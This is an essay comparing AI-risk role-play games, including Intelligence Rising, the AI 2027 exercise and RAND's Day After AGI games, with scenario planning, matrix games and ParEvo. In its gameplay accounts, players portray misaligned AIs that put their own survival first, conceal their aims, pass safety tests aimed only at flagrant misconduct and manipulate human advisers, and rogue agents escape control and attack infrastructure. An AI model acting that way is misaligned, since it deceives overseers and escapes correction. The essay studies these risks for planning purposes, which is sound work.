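Races came up constantly, and the companies almost always began to compete for the next advance when research was public. Their players spent much of the negotiating time telling both governments how important AI safety was, then neglected it themselves until the end or tried to get the governments to pay for it. Often, more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then had to roll separately for safety, and one failure was enough to cause a bad ending. If, hypothetically, three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance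 that all three were safe would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it would rather wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the arguments for caution well. This may not predict what company heads would do, because a player in the fourth hour of a game has a motive to deploy that a chief executive lacks. If the team delays, the game might finish before anyone learns how the story ends. Some groups agreed to pause earlier, before any team had reached the top of the tree. The facilitators say that this often prevented a catastrophe but was perhaps less realistic.

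Espionage was just as common. Players stole AI models or the secrets behind them, and the victims often discovered only near the end that years of work had leaked. When the runner-up realised that a rival was about to deploy, it sometimes attacked, usually by cyber operation but in a few games with nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories because it needed computing power, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

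The government players regulated late. They were still busy with misinformation and data protection while the companies were automating whole occupations, and by the fourth turn global stability had typically fallen to 2 or 3. The facilitators learned from this that players seldom acted early enough, but the harm from waiting was an assumption of the designers, who had built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early.

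Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The best endings came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on serious verification. Even then, the group typically had to roll a die to find out whether the technology was safe.

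More surprisingly, players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government, and to behave more predictably. This is not evidence about how the Chinese government would act, because the players came mostly from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The facilitators also doubt that players who felt confident in a role played it more accurately. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other after an election.

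The order in which worries appeared may matter more for communicating risk than who won. In the first couple of turns, players talked about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, particularly in games held before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Later they turned to catastrophe. A facilitator can begin with worries that newcomers already have and arrive at ones they might have dismissed at the start. But the higher levels of the technology tree contain more dangerous systems, so players would have to discuss them eventually, whatever they believed. Many players also resisted the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to control the future, although the East India Company offers a partial precedent.

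The facilitators think the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. In their view, it makes very powerful AI an acceptable subject for people who might otherwise find it too speculative to discuss at work, and it shows them how easily other people can defeat a good plan. They describe these views as impressions formed during and just after play, and leave measuring the game's effects to a separate study of players.

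The people who ran the game say it made them much more worried that an AI race could start a war. It also made them more willing to accept China winning such a race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had set the pace of progress in the game faster than they thought likely, but by 2024 they found that the real pace had come surprisingly close to it.

### Who played, and where

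Of the 43 games, five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members already tend to know and care about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people: seven each for university courses and for think tanks or charities, six each for student groups and non-academic training courses, four for AI companies, three for academic groups, two for insurance companies and three for other groups. Government is not listed as a category. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

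In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. At most four games had no such players. The players' knowledge made the moves more realistic. But most of the people the facilitators watched were already interested in AI, and many were already worried about it, so the facilitators' impressions are weak evidence of how the game would affect a sceptical minister or a member of the public.

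In the online games, teams played through shared slides and the chat service Discord. The facilitators noticed that people in the same room were less distracted by email and came up with more creative moves, partly because teammates argued with one another. Online games were also harder to run, since a facilitator had to follow several video calls and a stream of private messages to know what was going on. But the stories that emerged were much the same in both settings. An online game may be good enough for showing a group how a race might unfold. Organisers have more reason to hold the game in person if it depends on players being absorbed.

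### Playing the AI

Steven Adler's session was based on AI 2027, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. The written scenario has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, and which one occurs depends on decisions by the American and Chinese governments and a few other powerful groups. In the exercise, AI progresses at the forecast pace, but the players make the decisions and may reach an ending that isn't in the written scenario. The organisers hope the players will reach a peaceful one.

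Adler describes an exercise in which a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One player was the American president, another was the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Unlike the advisers in RAND's AI games, these characters have conflicting aims, and one of them is an AI.

Adler rolled dice at the start to determine his character's values. The exercise assumes, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. A system that pursues other values is called misaligned, and Adler's roll gave him one. The AI he played was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for people if the two conflicted.

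Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, where a failed roll at the end means the system is misaligned. When a person plays the AI, the danger can develop during the game. The president may have to decide whether to trust an AI adviser that has been helpful for three rounds, which is weak evidence of alignment because a misaligned AI that wanted to survive would be helpful too. The person playing the AI has to work out when to cooperate, what to conceal and whom to befriend. Adler says that playing the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. He also says the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, although he already knew the subject well.

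The project has since written about a more hopeful future. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, about a scenario in which the United States and China become extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would operate.

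In a variant of the game called "Plan A", the American government is far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect it to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In "Optimal China", China's government is the worried and competent one. A participant who played both reported that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. The participant's explanation was that the United States had more computing power and more allies, so China had little to offer an American government that wasn't interested in a deal. Kokotajlo thought that China could have bargained harder, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to do so. One session of each variant is too few to tell how much of the difference came from the starting positions and how much from the players.

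The same participant described how the AIs won. The AI player drew goals that made the AI hungry for power but unwilling to break certain ethical rules. American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misconduct, which it would not have committed, so they found nothing wrong. Before long everyone important had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited the humans' quarrels. One player had to speak for many AIs, some of which came into conflict because different people had written their instructions. During a power struggle inside one company, it mattered who was physically at the keyboard.

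That vividly shows how people might lose control without a battle. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. The doubt is reasonable, because a human plays the AI, and the people being persuaded have agreed to spend the day imagining that AI might take over.

### Versions for other players

Other groups have borrowed both designs. *AGI development role playing game*, written by someone who had enjoyed Intelligence Rising, gives instructions for a home-made version with 8 to 20 players and up to three organisers. It keeps the two governments and the companies Tencent and Alphabet, and adds a team of AI safety researchers. Each team receives a list of goals, resources and weaknesses. The author expects players to understand the basics of AI development and its risks before they start, so complete newcomers would need a longer briefing.

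The group Sentient Futures adapted the AI 2027 exercise for leaders of the animal movement. According to *AGI Animals Wargame*, the organisers first ran the exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a scenario about animal welfare, tested it at a conference and revised it for a session in Warsaw. Over three hours and four rounds, the players acted as governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and journalists. The organisers assigned these roles based on what people already knew. This reduces the need for briefing and produces better-informed moves, but fewer players have to take on an unfamiliar perspective.

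In the first half of 2026, D. Scott Phoenix tested a much larger game, The Endgame, in Berkeley before presenting it to AI executives at a conference. About 40 people played three rounds in small teams that included AI companies, investors, the public and the AI. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* is a critique by a game designer who took part and had known little about AI safety a month earlier. Teams had no budget or other resource to limit them, so players could declare almost anything and had to guess what the game master would allow. The team playing the public had nothing to do but be anxious for two rounds, and then attempted something like a coup. Players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals using a powerful model.

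The designer proposes changing The Endgame so that every team has limited resources and the AI players start as near-spectators, with secret abilities that grow each time a company trains a better model. A company would then profit from each new model while adding to a danger it couldn't measure. These changes would make the game more like Intelligence Rising, which has budgets and a technology tree, but a person would still play the AI.

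A commenter on the critique had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise. In both, the commenter wanted a faithful response to players' inventive strategies but felt that they got whatever ruling a busy game master could improvise. The AI Futures exercise took more than six hours and The Endgame an hour and a half, yet the commenter thought that they had "maybe learned approximately as much" from The Endgame. Gruetzemacher, a designer of Intelligence Rising who had watched many groups play, had the opposite experience. A cut-down version of Intelligence Rising takes about three hours, but he told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and "it just doesn't work". The commenter was describing only one player's experience and already knew the subject.

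## The case for scenario planning without roles

A group that plays Intelligence Rising sees one future per session and can't choose which. Scenario planners instead write several contrasting futures first, then ask what it would be sensible to do in each, without anyone playing a role such as the president of China. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007), a catalogue of scenario techniques, argues that people who don't think hard about the future risk being unprepared for it, and that because the future is uncertain, they should prepare for several plausible futures, not only the one they expect.

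### From nuclear war to oil prices

Scenario planning has early roots in thinking about a catastrophic risk. Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND and wrote about nuclear war, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace the practice to the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France used it for policies whose effects would last decades. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it in the late 1960s and became famous for coping well with the oil shock of 1973. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using it.

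Shell's approach, which descends from Kahn's, belongs to the "intuitive logics" school of scenario planning. Its followers reason in words about what might cause what, rather than calculating the future from a statistical model. Their best-known tool is the scenario matrix, which crosses two important uncertainties.

### Building a matrix, with an invented example

Planners begin with a question, and a narrow one works best. Suppose officials in a mid-sized European country must decide how to spend 200 million euros over the next ten years to protect the country from an AI catastrophe. Having a budget to allocate lets them tell which uncertainties matter, which they could not do if they asked only "What is the future of AI?"

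They then list the driving forces, the developments that could make one way of spending the money better than another. The officials come up with eight:

- the speed of AI progress
- the degree of cooperation among the leading governments
- whether researchers find reliable ways to control advanced systems
- the price of computer chips
- public opinion
- whether companies let anyone download their models
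- the supply of electricity
- the chance of a war over Taiwan

The officials score each force from 1 to 5 for importance and for uncertainty. Electricity supply gets 3 and 2, so they treat it as background. The speed of progress, cooperation, and the reliability of control methods all get 5 on both, but the grid has only two axes. The officials leave out control, arguing that researchers are more likely to solve that problem if slow progress or cooperation gives them time.

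Next they define the ends of each axis. Slow progress means a person still has to direct any project that takes an AI system longer than a few months in 2036. Fast progress means AI systems run whole research laboratories by 2030. Low cooperation means governments keep their work secret from one another, and high cooperation means they let foreign inspectors into their largest data centres. The officials also check that each end of one axis could occur with each end of the other. If fast progress made high cooperation impossible, one of the four cells would be empty.

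| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **High cooperation** | *Long Rehearsal*: inspectors have years to practise on weaker systems | *Hurried Treaty*: governments agree on inspections but the technology outruns them |
| **Low cooperation** | *Separate Camps*: rival blocs build their own systems and hide their accidents | *Sprint*: governments and companies race, and neglect safety to stay ahead |

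Each cell then becomes a story with causes and dates. In *Hurried Treaty*, an AI system following a badly worded instruction shuts down ports in three countries in 2028. The shutdown frightens the United States and China into admitting each other's inspectors. By 2030 the inspectors have learned to test that year's systems, but companies are already training much stronger ones. Almost everybody obeys the treaty, but a system that the tests were never designed for escapes control.

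Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, recommend five checks on a set of stories like this one. Each story should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and challenging to conventional opinion, and the stories should differ clearly from one another. They especially stress consistency. If a green-minded party wins an election, for example, carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy may both rise, so a planner shouldn't vary one while holding the other fixed. Consistency is easier to achieve in four stories than in a model with dozens of separately adjustable numbers.

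The officials can now test their spending options in each story. In *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013) compare this step to testing a design in a wind tunnel.

| Way to spend the money | *Long Rehearsal* | *Hurried Treaty* | *Separate Camps* | *Sprint* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train inspectors for an international body | Useful | Useful if they are ready by 2028 | Wasted | Wasted |
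| Build a national AI model | Little use | Wasted, since it is soon out of date | Useful if foreign suppliers cut the country off | Wasted |
| Keep hospitals, payments and power stations able to run without AI | Some use | Useful | Useful | Useful, unless the catastrophe is total |

Keeping essential services independent of AI is a robust choice because it helps in most of the stories and is wasteful in none. The value of training inspectors depends on which story comes true. The officials might therefore spend most of the money on keeping services independent and train a small group of inspectors that could be expanded quickly.

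Finally, they write down warning signs that would suggest the world is moving towards one story. One sign of *Hurried Treaty* would be a government telling a rival about an AI accident before journalists find out. The officials should also agree in advance on what they will do if a sign appears, because otherwise each of them could interpret events as evidence for the future they favour. For example, they could agree that two such disclosures by the end of 2028 will release the money for more inspectors.

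Real planners choose axes in much the same way. The UK's National Grid has published energy scenarios that differ in how far the economy cuts carbon emissions and how far energy production moves away from large central plants. The scenarios in a Dutch institute's *Law Scenarios to 2030*, which Wheatcroft and colleagues also describe, differ in how far law-making becomes international and whether states or private bodies make most of the rules.

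### The same question as a role-play

If the officials turned their question into a role-play, players representing the American and Chinese governments, rather than the officials, would decide whether governments cooperate, probably without meaning to settle it so early.

Suppose the facilitator announces the accident at the ports in the second round. The American player offers mutual inspections. The Chinese player agrees in principle but wants to inspect the American sites first, while the head of an American company privately asks the president for another six months. The players are still arguing about the order of inspections when the round ends. Then the next breakthrough comes, each side suspects the other of stalling, and the group ends up in *Sprint*.

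The accident surprises the players after they have made plans and promises they want to protect. The officials using the matrix were surprised while listing the driving forces, and anyone who reads the finished stories can look ahead to the ending. Players are likely to remember that a treaty everyone wanted fell apart over who would go first. But these players never got far enough to discover what readers of the matrix learn, that a treaty might hold and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

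Playing the game four times wouldn't necessarily produce the four stories. Races came up constantly in Intelligence Rising, so all four groups might end in *Sprint*. The officials would learn something about how hard it is to cooperate (or about the game's rules), but they would still know little about what to do if cooperation succeeded.

The better method also depends on who is planning. Wheatcroft and colleagues advise planners to separate what they can control from what they can only prepare for. For officials in a mid-sized European country, cooperation between the United States and China is mostly outside their control, so it makes sense to use it as an axis for their scenarios. For the American president's advisers, it is partly a decision, because the president can do a great deal to bring it about. A role-play would let them try that decision against an opponent. The European officials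 might have little to do in the same game, as players of less powerful teams found in early versions of Intelligence Rising, but they still have to decide how to spend their budget.

### What the planners can claim

Scenario planners' best argument is that a group considers several futures together. People who have just spent four hours role-playing one catastrophe may find it hard to believe that events could go another way. Comparing four stories reminds participants that each is only one possibility, and lets them look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

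A matrix also puts its assumptions in writing, where other people can examine them. A critic can point to the cell where the inspectors fail and ask why they weren't given more staff. In a free-form role-play, the equivalent assumption may be a quick ruling by the facilitator that nobody recorded. Scenario workshops need facilitators too, but a poor one can't decide mid-session that China's cyberattack has worked.

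People who did not attend a scenario-planning exercise can still use the scenarios it produces. National Grid publishes its energy scenarios, and a city considering a new heating system can test its plans against them. Wheatcroft and colleagues note, however, that general-purpose scenarios are less relevant to any particular decision. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on LessWrong, Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's planning group, found that the main benefit came from the decision-making that followed the scenarios, not from the scenarios themselves. If he was right, an organization gains very little from downloading published scenarios unless it uses them to make decisions.

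Finally, participants don't have to play a role. Some experts dislike pretending to be someone else, and some officials can't be seen playing a foreign leader, but they can still say what they think of a scenario. Avin, though an advocate of role-play, credits participatory futures workshops with giving policy advice legitimacy, because experts and other people with a stake in the decision have explored the scenarios together. These workshops take a lot of work, though, since the organisers need time from experts and must teach everyone else the subject.

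### Whether it improves judgement

The method's reputation rests largely on stories about companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. In the same year, the delivery company UPS bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops after its managers had considered four scenarios. The one that convinced them was "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market. This is a success for scenarios, but it fits poorly with the claim that planners weigh several futures together, since the managers seem to have been persuaded mostly by a single vivid story.

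Such stories leave out companies that planned just as carefully and failed. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but stronger firms may be more likely to have time for it. Phadnis and colleagues also searched for experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

Two of the experiments tested whether scenarios make people less confident, which would be an improvement if they started out overconfident. In a 1993 paper, Schoemaker proposed a reason they might. People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although every added detail can only make it less probable. If a story needs five events in a row and each has a 70 per cent chance of following the last, the whole story has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, chance of happening. Schoemaker suggested that scenario planners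 exploit this error to correct overconfidence, since managers who are too sure of one future come to take others seriously when the stories about them are believable.

In Schoemaker's experiments, business students estimated quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each estimate. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios, so they had become less confident, but the experiments had no comparison group. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek reported the opposite effect in 1996, in a study that had one. Psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no comparison group or because the business students were more familiar with their task.

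The third experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the effect of framing. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

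Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that wanted to choose investments, such as roads, railways and ports, for the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners. The researchers had written four scenarios by crossing two axes, and they randomly assigned 10 to 15 experts to each, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group.

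The experts first filled in a questionnaire, giving their opinion of each investment and how confident they were. They then read a brochure about their scenario, watched a video set in it, and discussed what transport the region would need. Each expert divided 100 points, in poker chips, among the investments and had to veto one to three as wasteful. They answered the questionnaire again, heard from the groups that had worked on the other scenarios, and then answered it a third time.

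Average confidence hardly changed. At the ocean port that hosted the second workshop, it was 81.1 per cent before the experts considered several scenarios and 81.4 per cent afterwards, although they had changed 69.5 per cent of their individual judgements. After working with only one scenario, they tended to move towards investments that suited it. When they changed their judgement of an investment their group had found useful, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changes. These shifts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same experts had just voted on which investments were useful or wasteful, and people like to be consistent.

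In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among strategies that left more or less room to change course later. The least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, received 65 per cent of their recommendations before the scenarios and 50 per cent afterwards. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is the best evidence that considering several futures makes people keep their options open, and it comes from practising planners. But the workshop had no comparison group that spent a day discussing ports without scenarios. The questionnaire also identified which strategies were flexible, so the experts may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

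In the first workshop, experts changed only 36 per cent of the judgements they had held with the highest confidence after working through one scenario, but almost 70 per cent of the rest. Scenarios may therefore not change the minds of people who firmly dismiss a catastrophic risk, such as someone who reads *Sprint* already certain that AI will never be dangerous. Part of the difference could be an artefact, since a person already at the top of the scale can't become more confident.

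These experiments were about profits, populations and ports. None was about a global catastrophe or measured whether people understood or cared more about one. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that the coronavirus pandemic has made it more urgent to test methods like scenario planning. By then, Derbyshire and colleagues had run three controlled experiments of their own, but the results were still under review. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research that evaluates scenarios, lists raising awareness as a side benefit of developing them but calls for more evidence.

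### Objections and replies

The officials in the example began with eight driving forces and kept two. If each force could turn out in only two ways, the eight would have 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Each cell of the matrix fixes two forces and leaves six open, so it contains 64 combinations, and the officials wrote a story about only one of them. They also left out whether anyone can reliably control advanced AI, which might matter more than both axes together. *Sprint* could end well if control proved easy, and *Long Rehearsal* could end terribly if it proved impossible.

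A planner can reply that nobody could use 256 stories. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite the common advice to stop at three to five, to avoid confusion. Planners can also bring the discarded forces back into the stories, as happened with the accident at the ports. That reply works if planners go back to their list, but they have little encouragement to do so once they have a tidy grid with four good names.

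A stronger objection from advocates of role-play is that the planners decide what every actor does. In *Hurried Treaty*, China admits American inspectors because the officials needed a story for the cooperative cell, and nobody present had the job of refusing. Wheatcroft and colleagues recommend asking outside experts to write or criticise the stories, since planners otherwise tend to choose futures they already know they can handle. An expert on China would improve the story a good deal, but an adviser has no stake in the negotiation and isn't looking for a way to cheat.

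Scenario planning also tends to leave out the most extreme futures, which is a serious fault when the subject is global catastrophe. Planners ask whether a scenario is plausible, and the most sceptical member of a group can often get it toned down. A company or ministry also has little reason to plan for a world in which it no longer exists. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, warn that planners need to learn from the past without relying on it so heavily that they overlook how the future could differ. Scenario planning is supposed to correct the neglect of unlikely events, but McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* lists this neglect among the biases that can spoil the planning itself.

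Planners have partial remedies, such as adding a stress test, a deliberately extreme scenario meant to find out what breaks. *The Current State of Scenario Development* likewise includes "wildcard" futures alongside the expected ones. The two-by-two grid produces only four scenarios, but planners can add a fifth.

However, a frightening story can discourage action. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* uses a theory of how people cope with stressful decisions to explain why one exercise failed. If managers can see only bad options, they may avoid the decision to protect themselves from stress, and a scenario workshop can then strengthen the inertia it was meant to overcome. The danger is obvious with global catastrophes, because the officials may find no spending option that would help much in the worst scenario. Role-players can feel helpless too, but they at least take some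 action during the exercise.

Planners cause some of the confusion about the matrix. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramírez and Wilkinson (2014) accept that other researchers call it the standard approach, but show that even planners of the same school interpret it in two ways, as a grid or as frames. On one reading of the difference, a planner using a grid looks for the four combinations of outcomes, whereas a planner using frames looks at the present from four positions and asks what each makes noticeable. Discarding six driving forces matters more with a grid, because the grid is supposed to cover the possibilities. Ramírez and Wilkinson want planners to choose knowingly between the two interpretations and to stop believing that the method is as easy as it looks, but they do not claim to have removed its drawbacks.

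### Matrix games

A matrix game is a type of role-play, unrelated to the two-by-two grid. The American game designer Chris Engle devised the format in the late 1980s. The name comes from a table of cue words that early players used as prompts, though later designers mostly dropped the table.

On each turn, a player announces an action, says what it will achieve, and gives reasons it should work. The other players may give reasons it shouldn't. Suppose the Chinese player says China will publish a list of its largest data centres and that the United States will agree to talks as a result. The player argues that satellites can see the buildings anyway, that the American president wants a deal before an election, and that American companies are tired of the race. An opponent replies that Congress will call the list incomplete.

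Designers disagree about what should happen next. In one common version, the player rolls two dice, adds one for each good reason, subtracts one for each good objection, and needs a total of at least 7. With three reasons and one objection, a roll of 5 is enough, which gives an 83 per cent chance of success. In an older version, an umpire judges the argument as a whole. For a strong argument, the player might need 3 or more on a single die, a 67 per cent chance. Other groups have everyone estimate the probability, then use the average as the chance of success for the roll. Estimates of 40, 50, 60, 60, 70 and 80 per cent would give a 60 per cent chance. Some facilitators skip the dice when everyone agrees.

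Players of a matrix game have to state their assumptions aloud, much as scenario planners do on paper, so an expert can correct a bad one before it determines the result. If the odds depend on how many reasons players give, the game rewards people who can think of many, whether or not the reasons are independent. If an umpire sets the odds, much depends on the umpire. If the group sets them, they will reflect any misconception the group shares.

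### ParEvo

ParEvo is an online method in which participants write branching stories about the future without taking roles. Rick Davies, an evaluator of aid programmes, based it on evolution. People produce variations, others select some of them, and the selected ones reproduce. *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works and reports on two exercises at CSER in Cambridge.

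The facilitator writes an opening paragraph. Each participant, working alone and anonymously, adds a paragraph about what happened next. Everyone then reads all the new paragraphs, chooses one and continues it. If nobody continues a paragraph, that storyline ends and nobody may return to it. After several rounds the remaining stories form a tree, and the participants say which stories they consider most and least likely, and which most and least desirable.

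One of the Cambridge exercises had up to ten participants and eight rounds, and finished with nine surviving storylines. Participants contributed 96 per cent of the expected paragraphs in that exercise and 93 per cent in the other, so most of them stayed interested. Sometimes one participant judged a storyline the most likely or most desirable future and another judged it the least. A planning team writing a single document would probably have negotiated such disagreements away, but here they stayed in the record.

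The first exercise kept more variety than the second. Four of its first-round storylines still had descendants at the end, compared with two in the second. Davies and colleagues call the second exercise slightly more exploratory, which seems inconsistent with their own counts, and they admit that it is hard to tell what participants were aiming for when none could see the others' choices. They have not yet established how the design of an exercise affects the variety of its stories, or what effect the stories have afterwards.

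The Cambridge researchers also applied the method to their own field. For *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023), people who study global catastrophic risk imagined how the field might develop. Conflict and reconciliation was one of the main themes of the analysis. Beard and colleagues concluded that the field needs ways to resolve disputes and should plan for how its research might interact with a real catastrophe.

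ParEvo partly addresses two objections to the matrix. No single analyst decides what every actor does, and a participant can write an extreme event without persuading a committee that it is plausible, though that storyline goes on only if somebody adds to it. But no participant represents the same actor from one paragraph to the next, so one writer can have a government sign a treaty and another can have it withdraw without any player feeling betrayed. Participants may also prefer to continue whichever story is more fun to write.

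### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Scenario matrix | ParEvo | Matrix game | Free role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what governments and companies do | The planners | Whoever writes the next paragraph | The player in that role, after argument | The player in that role, subject to the facilitator's ruling |
| When surprises enter | While planners list driving forces and write stories | With each new paragraph | When a rival acts or objects | When a rival acts or the facilitator announces an event |
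| Futures explored in one exercise | Usually four | Several | One | One |
| What remains afterwards | Stories, tested strategies and warning signs | A tree of stories with participants' ratings | A record of actions and arguments | Memories, and whatever notes someone took |
| Main weakness | Nobody resists the planners' story | Nobody defends an actor's interests throughout | Persuasive talkers have an advantage | Much depends on the facilitator and on who plays |

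Organisers can combine scenario planning with role-play. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe RAND games, reported in 1973, in which a game manager set scenarios for two opposing teams, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite practitioners and researchers who propose wargames as a form of scenario planning. Avin suggests that scenarios written with experts can serve as templates for role-play. The European officials could build their matrix first and then invite players to start inside *Hurried Treaty*, with the inspectors already in place. The players would look for ways to evade the treaty, which the officials had not done when they wrote the story.

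Running the role-play first is useful when planners don't yet know what their axes should be. If three groups of players all quarrel over who inspects first, the order of inspections belongs on the list of driving forces, even though the officials hadn't thought to include it. ParEvo could supply the starting material more cheaply, since its participants write alone and online. An organiser could then turn the storyline they disagree about most into a role-play.

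To play all four cells with groups the size of a usual Intelligence Rising session, the officials would need four sessions and 32 to 48 players, or one group for several days. They would probably do better to play only the scenario whose outcome depends most on how opponents react to each other, and leave the others as written scenarios.

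## The case for exercises as preparation and inquiry

A role-play that starts inside *Hurried Treaty* could be useful even if none of the players left more worried about AI. The European officials might discover, for example, that their inspectors have no legal right to enter a data centre at night. Many emergency planners and wargamers run exercises to find gaps like this in a plan, or to learn how people decide under pressure, before mistakes have serious consequences in a real crisis. Some are pleased if the players also come away more concerned. Others object to persuasion because it changes the decisions they are trying to study.

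### Finding what nobody thought of

Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who worked on wargames at RAND, remarked that however carefully people analyse a problem, they cannot list the things that would never occur to them. The designer Yuna Wong cites him in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) to explain that a good game leads people to insights they hadn't thought of. Other players help because they want different things. A health ministry's planner may assume that airlines will stop flying when told to, until the person playing the airline asks who will pay for it.

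*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in estimating the harm that advanced AI could do. Analysts usually list possible disasters and give each a probability, so a disaster missing from the list in effect gets a probability of zero. They also tend to infer future risks only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios to accompany the numerical estimates. An exercise is one way to do this.

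Elizabeth Bartels, in a 2020 dissertation called *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, distinguished four types of policy game by what an analyst wants from them:

- A system exploration game brings out how experts think the parts of a problem fit together.
- An alternative conditions game shows how decisions change when the organiser changes the circumstances.
- An innovation game produces new options.
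- An evaluation game tests options that somebody has already proposed.

None of these is meant to persuade the players. The type also affects how strictly the organiser has to control the scenario. An organiser looking for new options can improve the scenario after every session, but one testing whether an early warning makes ministers act faster has to give every group the same outbreak and change only the warning.

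### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND's games about advanced AI use a method called "The Day After", which RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* traces to earlier exercises on nuclear proliferation. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) apply it to AGI because they expect the American government to respond to one crisis after another rather than deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. Officials can prepare for those crises even while experts disagree about what AGI is.

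In the usual version, the players act as the president's security advisers in a world set 12 to 18 months from now but otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs them on a crisis and answers questions before they discuss how to respond. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider. Finally, they look back at their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to find what could have prevented the crisis.

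The players represent the interests of their offices but don't have to imitate real officeholders. They need no preparation for the two-hour session, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

A notetaker records the judgements the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wanted to have ready. The notes also cover needs that players only implied, which requires a good deal of interpretation. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions.

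The funding differs between reports. Smith and colleagues list gifts made or recommended by donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Founders Pledge, and say that donors have no influence over the findings. Several of these donors have long funded work on AI risk, and their money might affect which subjects RAND can afford to study even if it doesn't affect the results. RAND paid for its economic report from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and investment income.

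### Rogue agents and a Chinese advantage

Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, players wanted China's help in locking down networks. The government could hardly do both, so players looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. The scenario then moves forward a week, and players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories.

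The players naturally wanted to know who had attacked them, since RAND had withheld the answer. Less predictably, one of the four groups noticed that by the second turn the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications that the government needed to organise its response. All the groups wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only this one asked whether the phones would work.

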